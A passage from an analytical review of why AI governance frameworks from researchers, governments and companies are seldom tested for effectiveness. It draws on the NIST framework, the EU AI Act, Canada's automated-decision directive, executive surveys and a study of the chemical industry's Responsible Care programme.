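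The exclusions in *The Moral Check* offer a more recent but rougher comparison. Amin and colleagues read 518 papers in full and rejected 142 as purely normative discussion without concrete technical controls, in addition to the 118 untested blueprints. Together these make up half of the papers they read. Because of the problems with the paper's counts, this is at best an indication.

These figures describe what journals and conferences published, which depends on what researchers submitted. Editors who want more field studies will still publish few if they receive few. Showing that editors or reviewers prefer proposals would require records of submissions and rejections, ideally for papers of similar quality.

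Proposals may also attract more citations than tests, since each new framework paper has a reason to cite earlier frameworks. But tests could instead attract more, because good ones are so rare that anyone writing about the shortage may cite the same few. A fair comparison would need to match papers by age and venue, because older papers and those in prominent journals have had more chance to collect citations.

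Funding is another plausible cause, though there is little direct evidence for it. Education has a tradition of government-funded trials, while Berman and colleagues describe work on responsible AI as short of resources. This contrast doesn't show how much funders spend on new frameworks compared with tests of existing ones. *The Moral Check* had no grant, which shows only that a proposal can be produced without one.

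AI writing tools may have made proposals even easier to write. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that scientists who adopted language models for drafting produced 23.7 to 89.3 percent more papers, depending on their field and background. The researchers identified likely users from the wording of abstracts, which could introduce selection bias because someone who writes more papers has more chances to be identified. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet published a comment on the finding in 2026, and *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026) defends the link between AI use and output.

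*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) analysed about 1.1 million papers and preprints up to September 2024. It estimated that text modified by language models had grown fastest in computer science and was more common in crowded research areas. Work on AI governance overlaps with computer science, so AI-assisted governance proposals may also have increased. But the figures do not separate governance frameworks from other papers, or proposals from tests.

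### Replication and evidence synthesis

A single small study can't settle whether a checklist works, but several together might, if researchers repeat one another's work and someone combines the results. Greenberg and Buxton report that conference reviewers gave replications little credit, typically responding that someone had already done the study. The first test of a design is usually the weakest, because its creators run the test under favourable conditions. Rejecting later, tougher tests therefore excludes the evidence most likely to show the design's limits.

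*The Role of Protocol Papers, Scoping Reviews, and Systematic Reviews*, by Hillis, Bagheri and Marshall, also says that reviews synthesising existing research remain uncommon in computer science, including research on responsible AI. Scoping reviews map what researchers have studied and where the gaps are, while systematic reviews assess the quality of studies and combine their findings on a specific question. The lack of testing itself makes effectiveness harder to review, since a systematic review of whether checklists work needs studies that measured whether they work.

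Researchers can make a review more trustworthy by first publishing a protocol that describes how they will search for studies and which ones they will include. Readers can then see whether the plan changed after the results came in. Hillis and colleagues cite a survey of 3,066 systematic reviews in engineering, 99 percent of which had no registered protocol. They also searched IEEE Xplore, a large engineering database, for two phrases meaning "systematic review protocol". Only 16 of the 100 results were protocols. Most of the others merely used the term, often for a methods section published together with the results.

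Hillis and colleagues attribute this to unfamiliarity with protocols, a shortage of journals that publish them and different expectations across disciplines. These explanations are reasonable, but they offer them as impressions and did not survey researchers or editors. Registering a protocol also does not guarantee quality. Amin and colleagues registered one for their review, but the counts in the published review still conflict.

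### The case for proposing first

There are good reasons for conceptual work to come first in a young field. Before anyone can test whether a rule makes AI fairer, someone has to say what fairness means in that setting and what the rule requires. Researchers may also need to compare several ideas before choosing one for an expensive trial.

Greenberg and Buxton make the strongest version of this argument. They compare an early design to a sketch, which is supposed to be rough. A usability test of a sketch will find many faults, and may lead a team to abandon a promising idea or spend its time polishing its first one. Usability tests also tend to reveal problems more easily than benefits. They point to Sketchpad, a drawing program from 1963 that became one of the most influential systems in computer graphics. Nobody evaluated it at the time, and it would probably have done badly in a usability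 test because of its complicated controls and poor display. Berman and colleagues accept that too narrow a focus on evaluation could also suppress new ideas for responsible AI tools.

The comparison with inventions has limits. People could see for themselves whether Sketchpad let them draw, but a company that adopts an AI ethics checklist may not be able to tell whether its products would have been just as harmful without it. An organisation may also rely on a published framework immediately, even if its creators consider it preliminary.

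Greenberg and Buxton still expect researchers to give evidence. They want people who propose early designs to explain the alternatives they considered and the problems they expect. For modest variations on established ideas, they recommend tests that could prove the idea wrong, and they want the field to welcome replications. Many AI governance tools are now variations of this kind. A researcher who proposes another ethics checklist, after dozens of others, can't easily claim the freedom Greenberg and Buxton wanted for radical inventions.

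Catapang gives a different reason for separating the proposal from the test. The triple gate depends on thresholds, such as how large a gap between groups should stop a release. Researchers who set these after seeing the results could choose values that make the gates look successful. The protocol therefore fixes the main measures in advance: how often the gates block safe systems and how often they let risky ones through.

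Fixing the measures first is good practice, and it makes the framework easier to prove wrong than most. It doesn't require publishing the framework before running the test, since a researcher can register a protocol, carry it out, and report the framework and results together. Publishing early would still be useful if another team then ran the test. But that team would need access to working AI systems and, if Greenberg and Buxton are right about reviewers, could expect less credit for evaluating someone else's idea than for proposing its own.

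## Why governments adopt frameworks before measuring their effects

Governments are better placed than academics to test a framework because they can afford long studies and can pass laws that make companies supply data. Yet they usually adopt AI frameworks before anyone has measured the effects, and sometimes revise them before measurement starts. This has happened with the NIST framework in the United States, the EU's AI Act, and Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which requires federal departments to assess the risks of software that makes or supports decisions about people.

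Testing an AI governance framework requires a stated outcome, a baseline measured before the framework takes effect, a comparison group, and data from the organisations it covers. These are much easier to arrange early in the policy process than late.

### From demand to draft

In the United States, Congress used the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 to direct NIST to write its framework. The stated goal of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is to offer a voluntary resource to organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI. NIST could meet that goal by publishing a document, and nobody had set the agency a target for reducing any particular harm.

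A government under pressure to act has little reason to spend a year counting harms before adopting a framework, even though a baseline is hard to recover once organisations expect a rule and start changing their behaviour. Harms from AI are also difficult to count. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the first yearly review under the AI Act, drew on databases of AI incidents, which collect harms that somebody noticed and reported. These databases can show that a kind of harm exists, but not how common it is, unless someone also knows how often people used the systems involved.

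Drafters put more effort into consultation than into testing. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* overview describes 18 months of drafting with more than 240 organisations. NIST held three workshops and took comments on a concept paper and two drafts. Consultation can show whether a draft is clear and whether companies will accept it, so it is closer to a usability study than to a test of effectiveness.

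The European Commission also wrote an impact assessment for its April 2021 proposal, comparing the proposal with alternatives such as a voluntary label and compulsory rules for all AI systems. The Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of these assessments, gave the first version a negative opinion in December 2020 and accepted a revision in March 2021. The Board's scrutiny was serious, but the assessment it reviewed was a forecast of the proposal's effects.

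The table shows what an evaluator could have worked with in each case.

| What a test needs | NIST framework | EU AI Act | Canadian directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated outcome | Nine expected benefits, all about how organisations work | Protection of health, safety and fundamental rights, alongside wider use of AI | Transparency, accountability and procedural fairness |
| Baseline | None | Reported incidents, without rates | Past decisions, where departments kept records |
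| Comparison group | Organisations that choose not to adopt it | Few inside the EU once a rule applies to everyone | Systems that departments built or bought before April 2020 |
| Data from those covered | No duty to report | Reports of serious incidents, once the high-risk rules apply | Published impact assessments and reports on systems |

The nine benefits come from NIST's *Effectiveness of the AI RMF* (2023), a short chapter of the framework. They include a stronger organisational culture, better information sharing, and explicit procedures for deciding whether to launch a system, but not a reduction in the number of people harmed. An evaluator could test the launch procedures by counting how many systems organisations cancel or delay after adopting the framework.

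### Adoption

Organisations choose whether to use the NIST framework, so those that adopt it may already differ from those that don't. In *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, a report written under an agreement with NIST, Lane (2026) warns about this self-selection and recommends comparing how much outcomes change among adopters and non-adopters.

Adoption may also be too patchy to test easily. In *Evolving AI Risk Management*, Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2024) described companies' implementation of the practices that NIST and others recommend as "sporadic and selective at best". They proposed a scale for rating how far an organisation has progressed, which would be a compliance check.

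According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), Colorado's original AI Act recognised the framework as a basis for an affirmative defence, a legal argument that can defeat a claim even if the accusation is true. A company could therefore have gained some protection by following procedures that nobody had shown to reduce harm. Colorado repealed and replaced the statute in 2026.

Canada's directive, which took effect in April 2019, is compulsory for federal departments, so self-selection is less of a problem. Before using a system, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that scores the system's risk, and then meet the requirements for that score. Users of the assessment include the employment and transport agencies and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, as Kaye (2024) recounts in *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*.

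The directive originally covered only systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020. An evaluator could have compared how often officials overturned decisions made with older and newer systems. The comparison would have been imperfect, because newer software might be better for other reasons, but it would have taken little extra work if departments already recorded appeals.

### Review clauses

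A review clause requires someone to examine a law after it takes effect. *Review clauses in EU legislation* (2024), from the European Parliament's research service, describes such clauses as common practice. The AI Act has many, and artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that tracks the law, counts 18 after-the-fact evaluation tasks between 2025 and 2031.

Article 112 of the EU AI Act, as enacted in 2024, sets out the European Commission's main duties to review the law. Every year, the Commission must consider whether to change the list of banned AI practices or the list of high-risk uses. It must also report by 2 August 2028 on whether the supervision system needs to be more effective, and evaluate the whole regulation by 2 August 2029.

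The yearly reviews of the EU AI Act check whether its lists cover the right practices, not whether its rules protect anyone. The first review appeared in May 2026, almost 22 months after the Act entered into force. When the European Commission consulted member states in May 2025, most of those present saw no need to change the list of bans. The member states had little concrete data, because the bans had applied for about three months and no enforcement mechanism was operating. The Commission acknowledged that its own assessment had the same limitation.

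In its 2023 framework, NIST promised future evaluations of the framework's effectiveness, including ways to measure "bottom-line improvements" in the trustworthiness of AI systems. In its roadmap for the framework, NIST put measuring effectiveness fifth among ten priorities and planned to involve experts in programme evaluation, but warned that its part in the work would depend partly on resources. Neither document gives a date or a budget for the evaluations.

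Nearly four years after the framework's release, NIST's website still carries the same promise. The framework's main page lists later guidance on generative AI and critical infrastructure, but no evaluation of effects. Lane's January 2026 report comes closest to one, but it covers documents from formal standards bodies and only proposes a method. Lane found no shared way to measure whether developing standards promotes innovation and trust, and acknowledged that nobody had yet applied the proposed method to AI standards or to standards in general.

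Canada has reviewed its framework more often than either. The Government of Canada's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* covered accountability, transparency, quality assurance and the ways people can challenge a decision. It also examined problems with the directive's scope and the timing of published assessments. The government's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* then extended the rules to internal services such as hiring, and required departments to publish an assessment before launching a system. They also lengthened the interval between reviews to two years.

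A fourth review led to further changes in June 2025, including stronger requirements for testing and monitoring. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* attributes these changes to feedback from experts inside and outside the federal government. Expert feedback is a sensible way to find gaps in a rule, but it doesn't show whether filling in the questionnaire leads departments to make fairer decisions.

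Departments must report publicly on how effective and efficient their systems are, according to the Government of Canada's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*. But those reports don't evaluate the directive itself.

### Revision before results

Governments revised the American and European frameworks without evidence of how those frameworks affected harm. In July 2025 the White House used its AI Action Plan to tell NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the American framework. Version 1.0 remains available while NIST works on the revision. NIST now uses "super intelligence" as the heading for this work, but its topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), last modified on 30 September 2026, still lists the framework under its original name.

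The EU postponed much of the AI Act before those parts had applied. Euronews (2025) reported that the delay, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, would affect uses such as analysing CVs, marking school exams and assessing loan applications. Stand-alone high-risk systems must now comply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. AI safety components in products covered by other EU laws have until 2 August 2028, according to *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*, a summary by the law firm Loyens & Loeff. The Act's bans have applied since February 2025, and a duty to label AI-generated content began on 2 December 2026.

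These delays leave little time for evaluation. Unless the review dates also move, the Commission will report on supervision the day the high-risk rules for products begin, eight months after those for stand-alone systems. The evaluation of the whole Act will follow a year later. Because evaluators need time to collect data and write, they may have only about a year of experience to study, even for stand-alone systems.

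The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the changes, says that late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities had together made compliance more burdensome than expected. It also softens companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI, citing data that the duty burdened smaller companies in particular.

Costs were visible first because companies start paying when they prepare for a rule, while any protection comes only after the rule applies. A government that revises a law early will tend to have evidence of its costs but very little of its benefits. The delay was still defensible, because it would have been hard to justify holding companies to rules before the standards for meeting them existed.

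The same regulation tightened the Act in another respect by banning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Lawmakers could see the harm from "nudification" apps without a formal evaluation, but it will take a separate study to find out whether the ban reduces that harm.

Canada's directive remains in force, but it is narrower than the general AI law the government once wanted. The bill for that law lapsed before the 2025 election. According to Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026), a legal guide, a privacy bill introduced in June 2026 deliberately omits AI but covers some automated decision systems.

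### Why governments look ahead more than back

Governments treat other kinds of regulation in much the same way. The economist Greenstone (2009) complained in *Toward a Culture of Persistent Regulatory Experimentation and Evaluation* that US agencies mostly analyse a rule's costs and benefits before introducing it, when they know least about it. The OECD's *Regulatory Policy Outlook 2021* found that its members' arrangements for evaluating rules after adoption were less developed than those for assessing them beforehand.

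Part of the reason is procedural. Since 1981, US presidents have required most agencies to submit an analysis of major new rules to the White House before issuing them. An agency may be unable to issue its rule if it skips this step, but it usually loses nothing by neglecting a later evaluation, because the rule stays in force.

A legal duty to review helps only if the law specifies what the review must find out. The European Court of Auditors (2018), in *Ex-post review of EU legislation*, judged the EU's review system well established but incomplete, and traced many of its weaknesses to a lack of common definitions for review clauses. Officials can satisfy a loosely worded clause by describing how implementation is going.

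Measuring a rule's effects after adoption is more important because forecasts are unreliable. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared forecasts with later findings for more than two dozen rules, mostly on the environment and workplace safety, and found that regulators had overestimated total costs more often than they had underestimated them. An impact assessment for AI is unlikely to be more accurate, since the technology may change completely between the forecast and enforcement.

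For standards, Lane gives two further reasons. The data needed to trace the effects of public investment in science have been poor, and people often treat finishing a standard as an achievement in itself. Lane also notes that full evaluations can be expensive, but cites a proposal that puts the expense in proportion. A US task force recommended $5 million a year for outside evaluation of a national programme of AI research resources, whose proposed budget was $2.6 billion over six years:

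(6 × $5 million) / $2,600 million ≈ 1.2 percent

Evaluation adds little to the cost of a large programme, but a good evaluation of a voluntary document like NIST's might cost more than the drafting did, which may be why NIST made its promise conditional on resources.

Political incentives probably matter too. Officials who backed a rule have little to gain from a study that might show it failed, and its opponents may prefer to repeal it without waiting for one. These three cases fit that explanation but can't prove it, because delay, changes of government and lack of money would produce a similar record.

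### How much evidence a rule should need

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) defend acting early in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They value evidence but argue that setting the standard too high leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. New or hard-to-measure harms will always have less evidence behind them, and AI companies control much of the relevant information. They also point out that the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries called for more research to delay regulation.

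They argue that early rules should be "evidence-seeking", and list 15 regulatory goals, including registration of models, independent risk assessments, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Most would require companies to document or disclose something, and few would limit what companies may build. A government can reasonably demand less proof for a reporting duty than for a ban, because the reports will help it decide whether a ban is necessary.

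In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science*, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) ask governments to be clear about what counts as credible evidence and to help produce more of it. Their proposals include encouraging companies to test models before release, making companies more transparent about safety, monitoring harm after release and protecting outside researchers who investigate AI systems in good faith.

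The two papers therefore recommend many of the same measures and differ less than their titles suggest. The main difference is that Casper and colleagues worry more that demands for proof will become an excuse for doing nothing, while Bommasani and colleagues put more weight on grounding rules in credible evidence.

People who emphasize the harm from untested rules disagree more fundamentally. Thierer, in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), argues that developers should be free to experiment by default, and that anyone who wants to restrict them should have to show serious harm. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, took a milder position in September 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill on frontier models. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but objected to a solution that lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems.

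There is evidence that digital rules can do harm. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store around the time the EU's data protection law took effect. They found that the law led about a third of the available apps to leave, and that launches of new apps fell by half. The study did not measure how much privacy people gained, so it can't show that the law did more harm than good, but it is a reason not to assume that an untested rule is harmless.

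An invented example helps to separate the disagreements. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a risk is real. If it is, a rule would prevent harm worth 10 a year. The rule costs 2 a year whether the risk is real or not, and one year is enough to find out. Over ten years, the expected net benefits are:

- Adopt now and never revisit: 10 × (0.3 × 10 − 2) = 10
- Wait a year, then adopt only if the risk is real: 9 × 0.3 × (10 − 2) = 21.6
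- Adopt now, then repeal after a year if the risk is not real: (0.3 × 10 − 2) + 21.6 = 22.6

With these numbers, the timing of adoption matters much less than whether the government acts on what it learns. Thierer's side could reply that governments rarely repeal rules, so the realistic choice is between the first two options. Casper and colleagues could reply that a year of waiting teaches little if companies have no duty to disclose anything, so the second option is unrealistic. Researchers could investigate both of these claims about how institutions behave.

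When they discuss evidence, all sides also tend to mean evidence about the dangers of AI, and much less often evidence about whether a policy works. Tiedrich (2026), in *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, argues that better evaluation of AI systems would reduce policymakers' uncertainty and lead to faster, more confident decisions. It probably would, but it would not test the policies themselves. Incident reporting and disclosure would supply some of the missing baselines and data, but researchers would still have to choose an outcome to measure and find a comparison group.

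### Principles as preparation for law

Some frameworks may be useful even if they never directly change a company's behaviour. In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, Abbott and Snidal (2000) argue that governments can reach non-binding agreements more easily than treaties, and that such agreements let them learn and compromise before they commit. For AI, this suggests judging principles by whether they help governments agree and write compatible laws.

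The wording of the OECD's definition of an AI system can be traced from one document to the next. The OECD adopted the definition in 2019 as part of its non-binding AI principles. It described a machine-based system that, for objectives set by humans, makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "influencing real or virtual environments". The US Congress used almost identical words in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. NIST adapted the OECD's definition for its risk framework and acknowledged the source.

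The EU adopted the OECD's definition less directly. The Commission's 2021 proposal echoed some of the OECD's language but also tied the definition to a list of programming techniques. In November 2023 the OECD revised its definition, adding that a system infers from its inputs how to produce outputs. The final AI Act dropped the list and closely followed the revised wording. Language from a non-binding text was now part of the law in 27 countries, and American and European rules described AI in similar terms.

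The change in the EU's draft is the more persuasive evidence of the OECD's influence, since the legislators started with a different text and moved towards the OECD's. But officials from the same governments took part in both processes, and they might have arrived at similar wording without the OECD.

Governments can also agree on a definition of AI more easily than on a value such as fairness. They can agree on what counts as AI while disagreeing about how strictly to regulate it, but to agree on a principle of fairness they must decide which inequalities are acceptable. Even a shared definition needs interpretation. In February 2025 the European Commission had to publish guidelines explaining which software the AI Act's definition covers, and an American court could interpret nearly the same words differently.

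## Why companies adopt frameworks but seldom open them to testing

A company could test its own AI framework more easily than a university or ministry could, because it already holds the records and can introduce a procedure in some teams before others. But a company gets many of the benefits of a framework just by adopting it, and an outside test could put those benefits at risk.

### The benefits of adoption

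In November 2020, the pharmaceutical company AstraZeneca published five principles for the ethical use of data and AI. Mökander and Floridi (2022), in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, say the main aim was to help employees and partners manage the risks of AI. The principles could also strengthen the company's brand, and the procedures behind them could help it obey current laws and prepare for new ones. They add that effective governance can help companies recruit staff and keep data secure. A company's brand can benefit as soon as it publishes its principles, but better data security depends on whether staff follow them.

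Writing down its practices can also help a company coordinate its work. Tabassi, Tanner and Wirtschafter (2026) examined the first reports that organisations filed under the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7-backed scheme in which developers of advanced AI disclose how they manage risks. They found that preparing the reports helped companies internally as well as externally, but the format was so flexible that readers could not easily compare companies.

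Companies sometimes publish a framework because investors ask for one. World Benchmarking Alliance's *2025 AI CIC Progress Report* (2025) describes a group of investors who pressed companies on ethical AI. More companies published principles, and some said the pressure had prompted or hastened their decision. The investors still found large gaps in what companies disclosed about applying those principles. A business customer may also ask suppliers whether they have an AI policy, and a supplier that has one can answer yes without showing that anyone follows it.

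### The incentive to avoid a test

An example with invented numbers shows how little a buyer learns from a policy that nearly everyone has. Suppose a hospital is choosing a supplier of AI software, and half of the suppliers are careful. If 98 percent of careful firms and 98 percent of careless firms publish a policy, the chance that a firm with a policy is careful is:

(0.5 × 0.98) / (0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.98) = 50 percent

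The hospital knew that much before it read the policy. Now suppose that 90 percent of careful firms and 30 percent of careless ones would pass an independent audit. The chance that a firm which passes is careful is:

(0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.30) = 75 percent

For a firm that fails the audit, the chance that it is careful drops to 12.5 percent. The audit helps the hospital because a careless firm finds it harder to pass an audit than to publish a policy. The audit would not show that a firm's framework had made the firm careful.

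Careful firms might seem to have good reason to volunteer for the audit. But if the hospital already accepts a policy as sufficient, passing brings no extra sales and failing could lose some. Firms also lose little by staying silent while audits are rare. Suppose one in ten firms of each kind takes the audit, and firms publish only passes. A firm with no published pass is then almost as likely to be careful as any other:

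(0.5 × 0.91) / (0.5 × 0.91 + 0.5 × 0.97) ≈ 48 percent

If every firm took the audit, the hospital could infer that a firm reporting no result had failed, and the figure would be 12.5 percent. Each firm can therefore safely wait for the others to go first. A law could end the waiting by requiring audits, but much depends on its wording. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, gave employers wide discretion over whether it covered their hiring software.

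A bad result can also create legal risk. In an American lawsuit, the other side can usually demand relevant internal documents. If those included a report that a model treated some applicants unfairly, the company would struggle to claim it didn't know. The company could have its lawyers commission the study in the hope of keeping it confidential, but then other companies would learn nothing from it. An untested policy carries less of this risk and may help in court, as the NIST framework could have done under Colorado's original AI Act.

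A company that tests its framework might discover that a procedure wastes staff time, or find a fault before a customer does. But it can get both benefits from a private test and decide later whether to publish the results.

Many executives are not sure they would pass an outside test of their AI governance. In Grant Thornton's *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026), 78 percent of 950 senior business leaders lacked strong confidence that they could pass an independent AI governance audit within 90 days. Some of them may still have expected to pass, and Grant Thornton sells advisory services, so it has an interest in reporting such doubts. Still, managers who are unsure of passing have a reason not to volunteer for a test.

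### Surveys of executives

In September 2026, the accounting and consulting firm EY announced a survey and warned that companies' controls were not keeping pace with their use of AI (EY, 2026). *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey*, a consultant's commentary, gives the main figures (Neely, 2026). The 202 respondents were senior decision-makers at US public companies worth more than a billion dollars. Of these, 98 percent reported a formal AI governance policy, but 26 percent said they could not detect unauthorised AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) in their own systems. Forty-seven percent acknowledged that their company had at some point bypassed governance to meet an AI deployment deadline.

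Gonzalez (2026), in *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance*, presents the 47 percent as a share of all the decision-makers, but Neely's wording could mean 47 percent of the 91 percent whose companies were piloting or deploying AI agents, or about 43 percent of the whole sample. This difference is small compared with the other uncertainties. Executives can report only the bypasses they know about, so the true share could be higher. But they could answer yes on the basis of a single bypass, so the figure does not show that companies routinely ignore their policies.

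The survey also can't show whether having a policy makes a difference, because only about four of the 202 companies lacked one.

*AI governance has entered its next phase* (Jackson and McLain, 2026) presents the survey for EY, which has a commercial interest in the results because it sells assurance and technology-risk services. McLain is a deputy leader for AI in assurance at the firm. Neely reports that 92 percent of companies that had put AI deployments through a formal assurance review found problems, and that the reviews then changed decisions about deployment. This finding is especially convenient for a firm that sells assurance. If executives remember accurately, it is evidence of a change in practice, which the 98 percent figure is not, but it does not show whether the reviewed systems did less harm.

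The American Arbitration Association's research institute, the AAA-ICDR Institute, found a similar contrast in its report *The AI Governance Gap*. It surveyed 500 senior legal and executive leaders at organisations with annual revenues of at least $100 million. Of these organisations, 87 percent had formal principles or policies, but only 22 percent of respondents said these worked effectively in practice. Another 56 percent described good structures with inconsistent execution, and 20 percent saw a significant gap between policy and practice.

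The 22 percent figure reflects opinions about effectiveness, not measurements. Other answers suggest that many organisations lack the information to form a sound opinion. While 72 percent applied governance during development and testing, only 44 percent applied it when monitoring systems after release, when most harm to users would appear. Only 28 percent had a systematic way to feed lessons from incidents back into their frameworks.

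The association also has a financial interest in the subject, because it earns fees from resolving business disputes. These interests don't prove that either sponsor's figures are wrong, but both surveys rely on executives' descriptions of their own organisations, and both support the conclusion that companies need more help.

Adoption looks weaker in companies' public disclosures. The AI Company Data Initiative's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026) found that few companies publicly commit to AI governance frameworks, and that many publish AI strategies without making clear how they carry them out. This is consistent with EY's 98 percent, since a large American company can have an internal policy without making a public commitment. Thomson Reuters reports that 76 percent of companies with an AI strategy had management oversight, but only 41 percent had taken steps such as making their AI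 policies accessible to employees, who are unlikely to follow a policy they can't read.

### Certification to ISO/IEC 42001

Some companies pay for an outside check through certification. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to control its work on AI. The organisation must assess risks, consider how its systems could affect people, keep records, audit itself and correct the faults it finds. An auditor from a certification body reviews the documents, then interviews staff and samples records to see whether the organisation follows its own procedures. A certificate normally lasts three years, with shorter audits in between.

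This is a compliance check, and a buyer can learn more from it than from a policy on a website. But the organisation sets its own objectives, chooses most of what to measure, and decides which parts of the business the certificate covers. The standard sets no minimum accuracy for models and no maximum gap in error rates between groups. A lender could therefore earn a certificate for regularly reviewing its credit decisions while rejecting more creditworthy applicants than an uncertified competitor. The auditor would not make that comparison or estimate how many people the lender would have rejected without the management system.

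The value of a certificate also depends on how often careless companies get one. Certification bodies have a reason to be lenient because applicants pay them, although accreditation agencies supervise many of these bodies to limit this. If 80 percent of the careless firms in the hospital example passed, instead of 30 percent, a pass would raise the chance that a firm was careful from 50 to only about 53 percent.

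### Ethics washing and practical obstacles

Critics use the term "ethics washing" for ethical commitments that make a company look responsible without changing how it works. In 2019, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who served on the expert group behind the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI, accused industry of cultivating ethical debate to buy time and delay effective regulation. Companies can use tools the same way. Berman and colleagues cite research by Metcalf and others, which found that companies can co-opt algorithmic impact assessments to further their own interests.

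The shortage of tests gives the charge some support, since a company confident in its framework would have less to fear from testing. But a sincere company might also refuse. Testers may need to see unreleased products, or personal data that the company has a legal duty to protect. Tests also cost money and take engineers' time.

Products and policies also change quickly. By the time a year-long study ends, the company may have withdrawn the model and rewritten the policy that the study tested. Commercial pressure makes long tests even less attractive. EY's *autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026) reports that 85 percent of technology leaders in a separate poll put speed to market ahead of exhaustive vetting.

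These obstacles are real, but they do not justify refusing every test. Researchers can sign confidentiality agreements and publish only combined results. Rapid change is a stronger argument against spending a year studying one model than against studying a review procedure, which may outlast many models. The evidence on cost is mixed. In the arbitration survey, only 6 percent of leaders chose adequate resources as the main difference between effective and ineffective governance, the lowest share for any option. But the question was about governance in general, and a controlled study could cost far more than routine paperwork.

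Outsiders can rarely observe a company's motives, but they can observe whether it refuses even cheap tests and whether it keeps its public promises. Several groups have checked whether frontier developers kept their safety commitments. Outsiders can also study whether companies that adopt an industry code behave better than those that don't, whatever their reasons for adopting it.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

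The classic study of that question concerns pollution. During the 1980s, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent, and in 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry's main US trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt. Nash found that trade associations impose environmental codes of this kind in industries that the public and government distrust or consider unsafe.

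King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe a programme with many requirements and little enforcement. A board member of the association that ran it called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no pollution targets. A company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress each year and were not required to have an outsider verify it. The association had never expelled a member for falling short.

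King and Lenox saw two ways such a programme could fail. Companies with poor records might join to disguise them, or members might adopt the code on paper without making the effort it required. In both cases the programme would act as a "smoke screen" that made companies look alike to outsiders. It would also provide a kind of insurance, because a member that had an accident could say it had followed accepted practice. But the programme could also succeed without penalties, if members embarrassed poor performers in meetings, adopted new values or shared useful methods.

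To find out which happened, they used reports on toxic emissions that US factories above a certain size must file with the Environmental Protection Agency. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. The programme had 130 members among these companies in 1990 and 160 by 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of the most dangerous substances counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the mildest. For each year they then predicted a facility's emissions from its size and its branch of the industry, and compared the prediction with what the facility reported:

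relative emissions = reported emissions − predicted emissions

A company counted as improving if this figure, averaged across its facilities, fell from one year to the next. King and Lenox estimated whether members improved faster than non-members after allowing for differences in size, public visibility, existing pollution and dependence on chemicals. They also ran a version of the analysis that controlled for any differences between companies that stayed constant over time.

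They found no evidence that Responsible Care sped up improvement among its members. Lenox went further in an interview for Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), which reports that members improved significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole. Larger and better-known companies were more likely to join, as one would expect if reputation was a motive. So were companies that polluted more than others in their branch of the industry.

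The study was a quasi-experiment in which companies chose whether to join the programme. Some may have joined because they expected trouble cutting their emissions, which would make the programme look worse than it was. Non-members may also have picked up better methods from members, which would hide a real benefit. Toxic emissions were only one of the programme's concerns, which also included worker safety and emergency planning. The study is therefore stronger evidence that membership was a poor guide to a company's progress than that the programme slowed that progress. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

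AI frameworks resemble Responsible Care when they require procedures and let each company set its own targets, but they are harder to test. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care without any company's permission because the law required both members and non-members to report their emissions, and the reports began before the programme did. Researchers have no comparable record of the harm that each company's AI systems cause, so they usually depend on companies for access.

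### AstraZeneca's audit

AstraZeneca did let researchers observe an audit of its AI governance. In the last quarter of 2021 it commissioned an outside firm to check how far it had put its AI principles into effect. The auditors examined the company's overall governance and looked more closely at selected projects. Mökander and Floridi followed the preparations and the audit for 12 months, joining weekly meetings, reading working documents and interviewing 18 people.

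AstraZeneca struggled to decide what the principles applied to. Internal auditors worried that a narrow definition of AI would miss risks, while some managers and statisticians feared that a broad one would burden well-established methods. The company settled on a list of examples. The rules covered an automated test that assigned patients to groups in a clinical trial, but not a routine statistical test.

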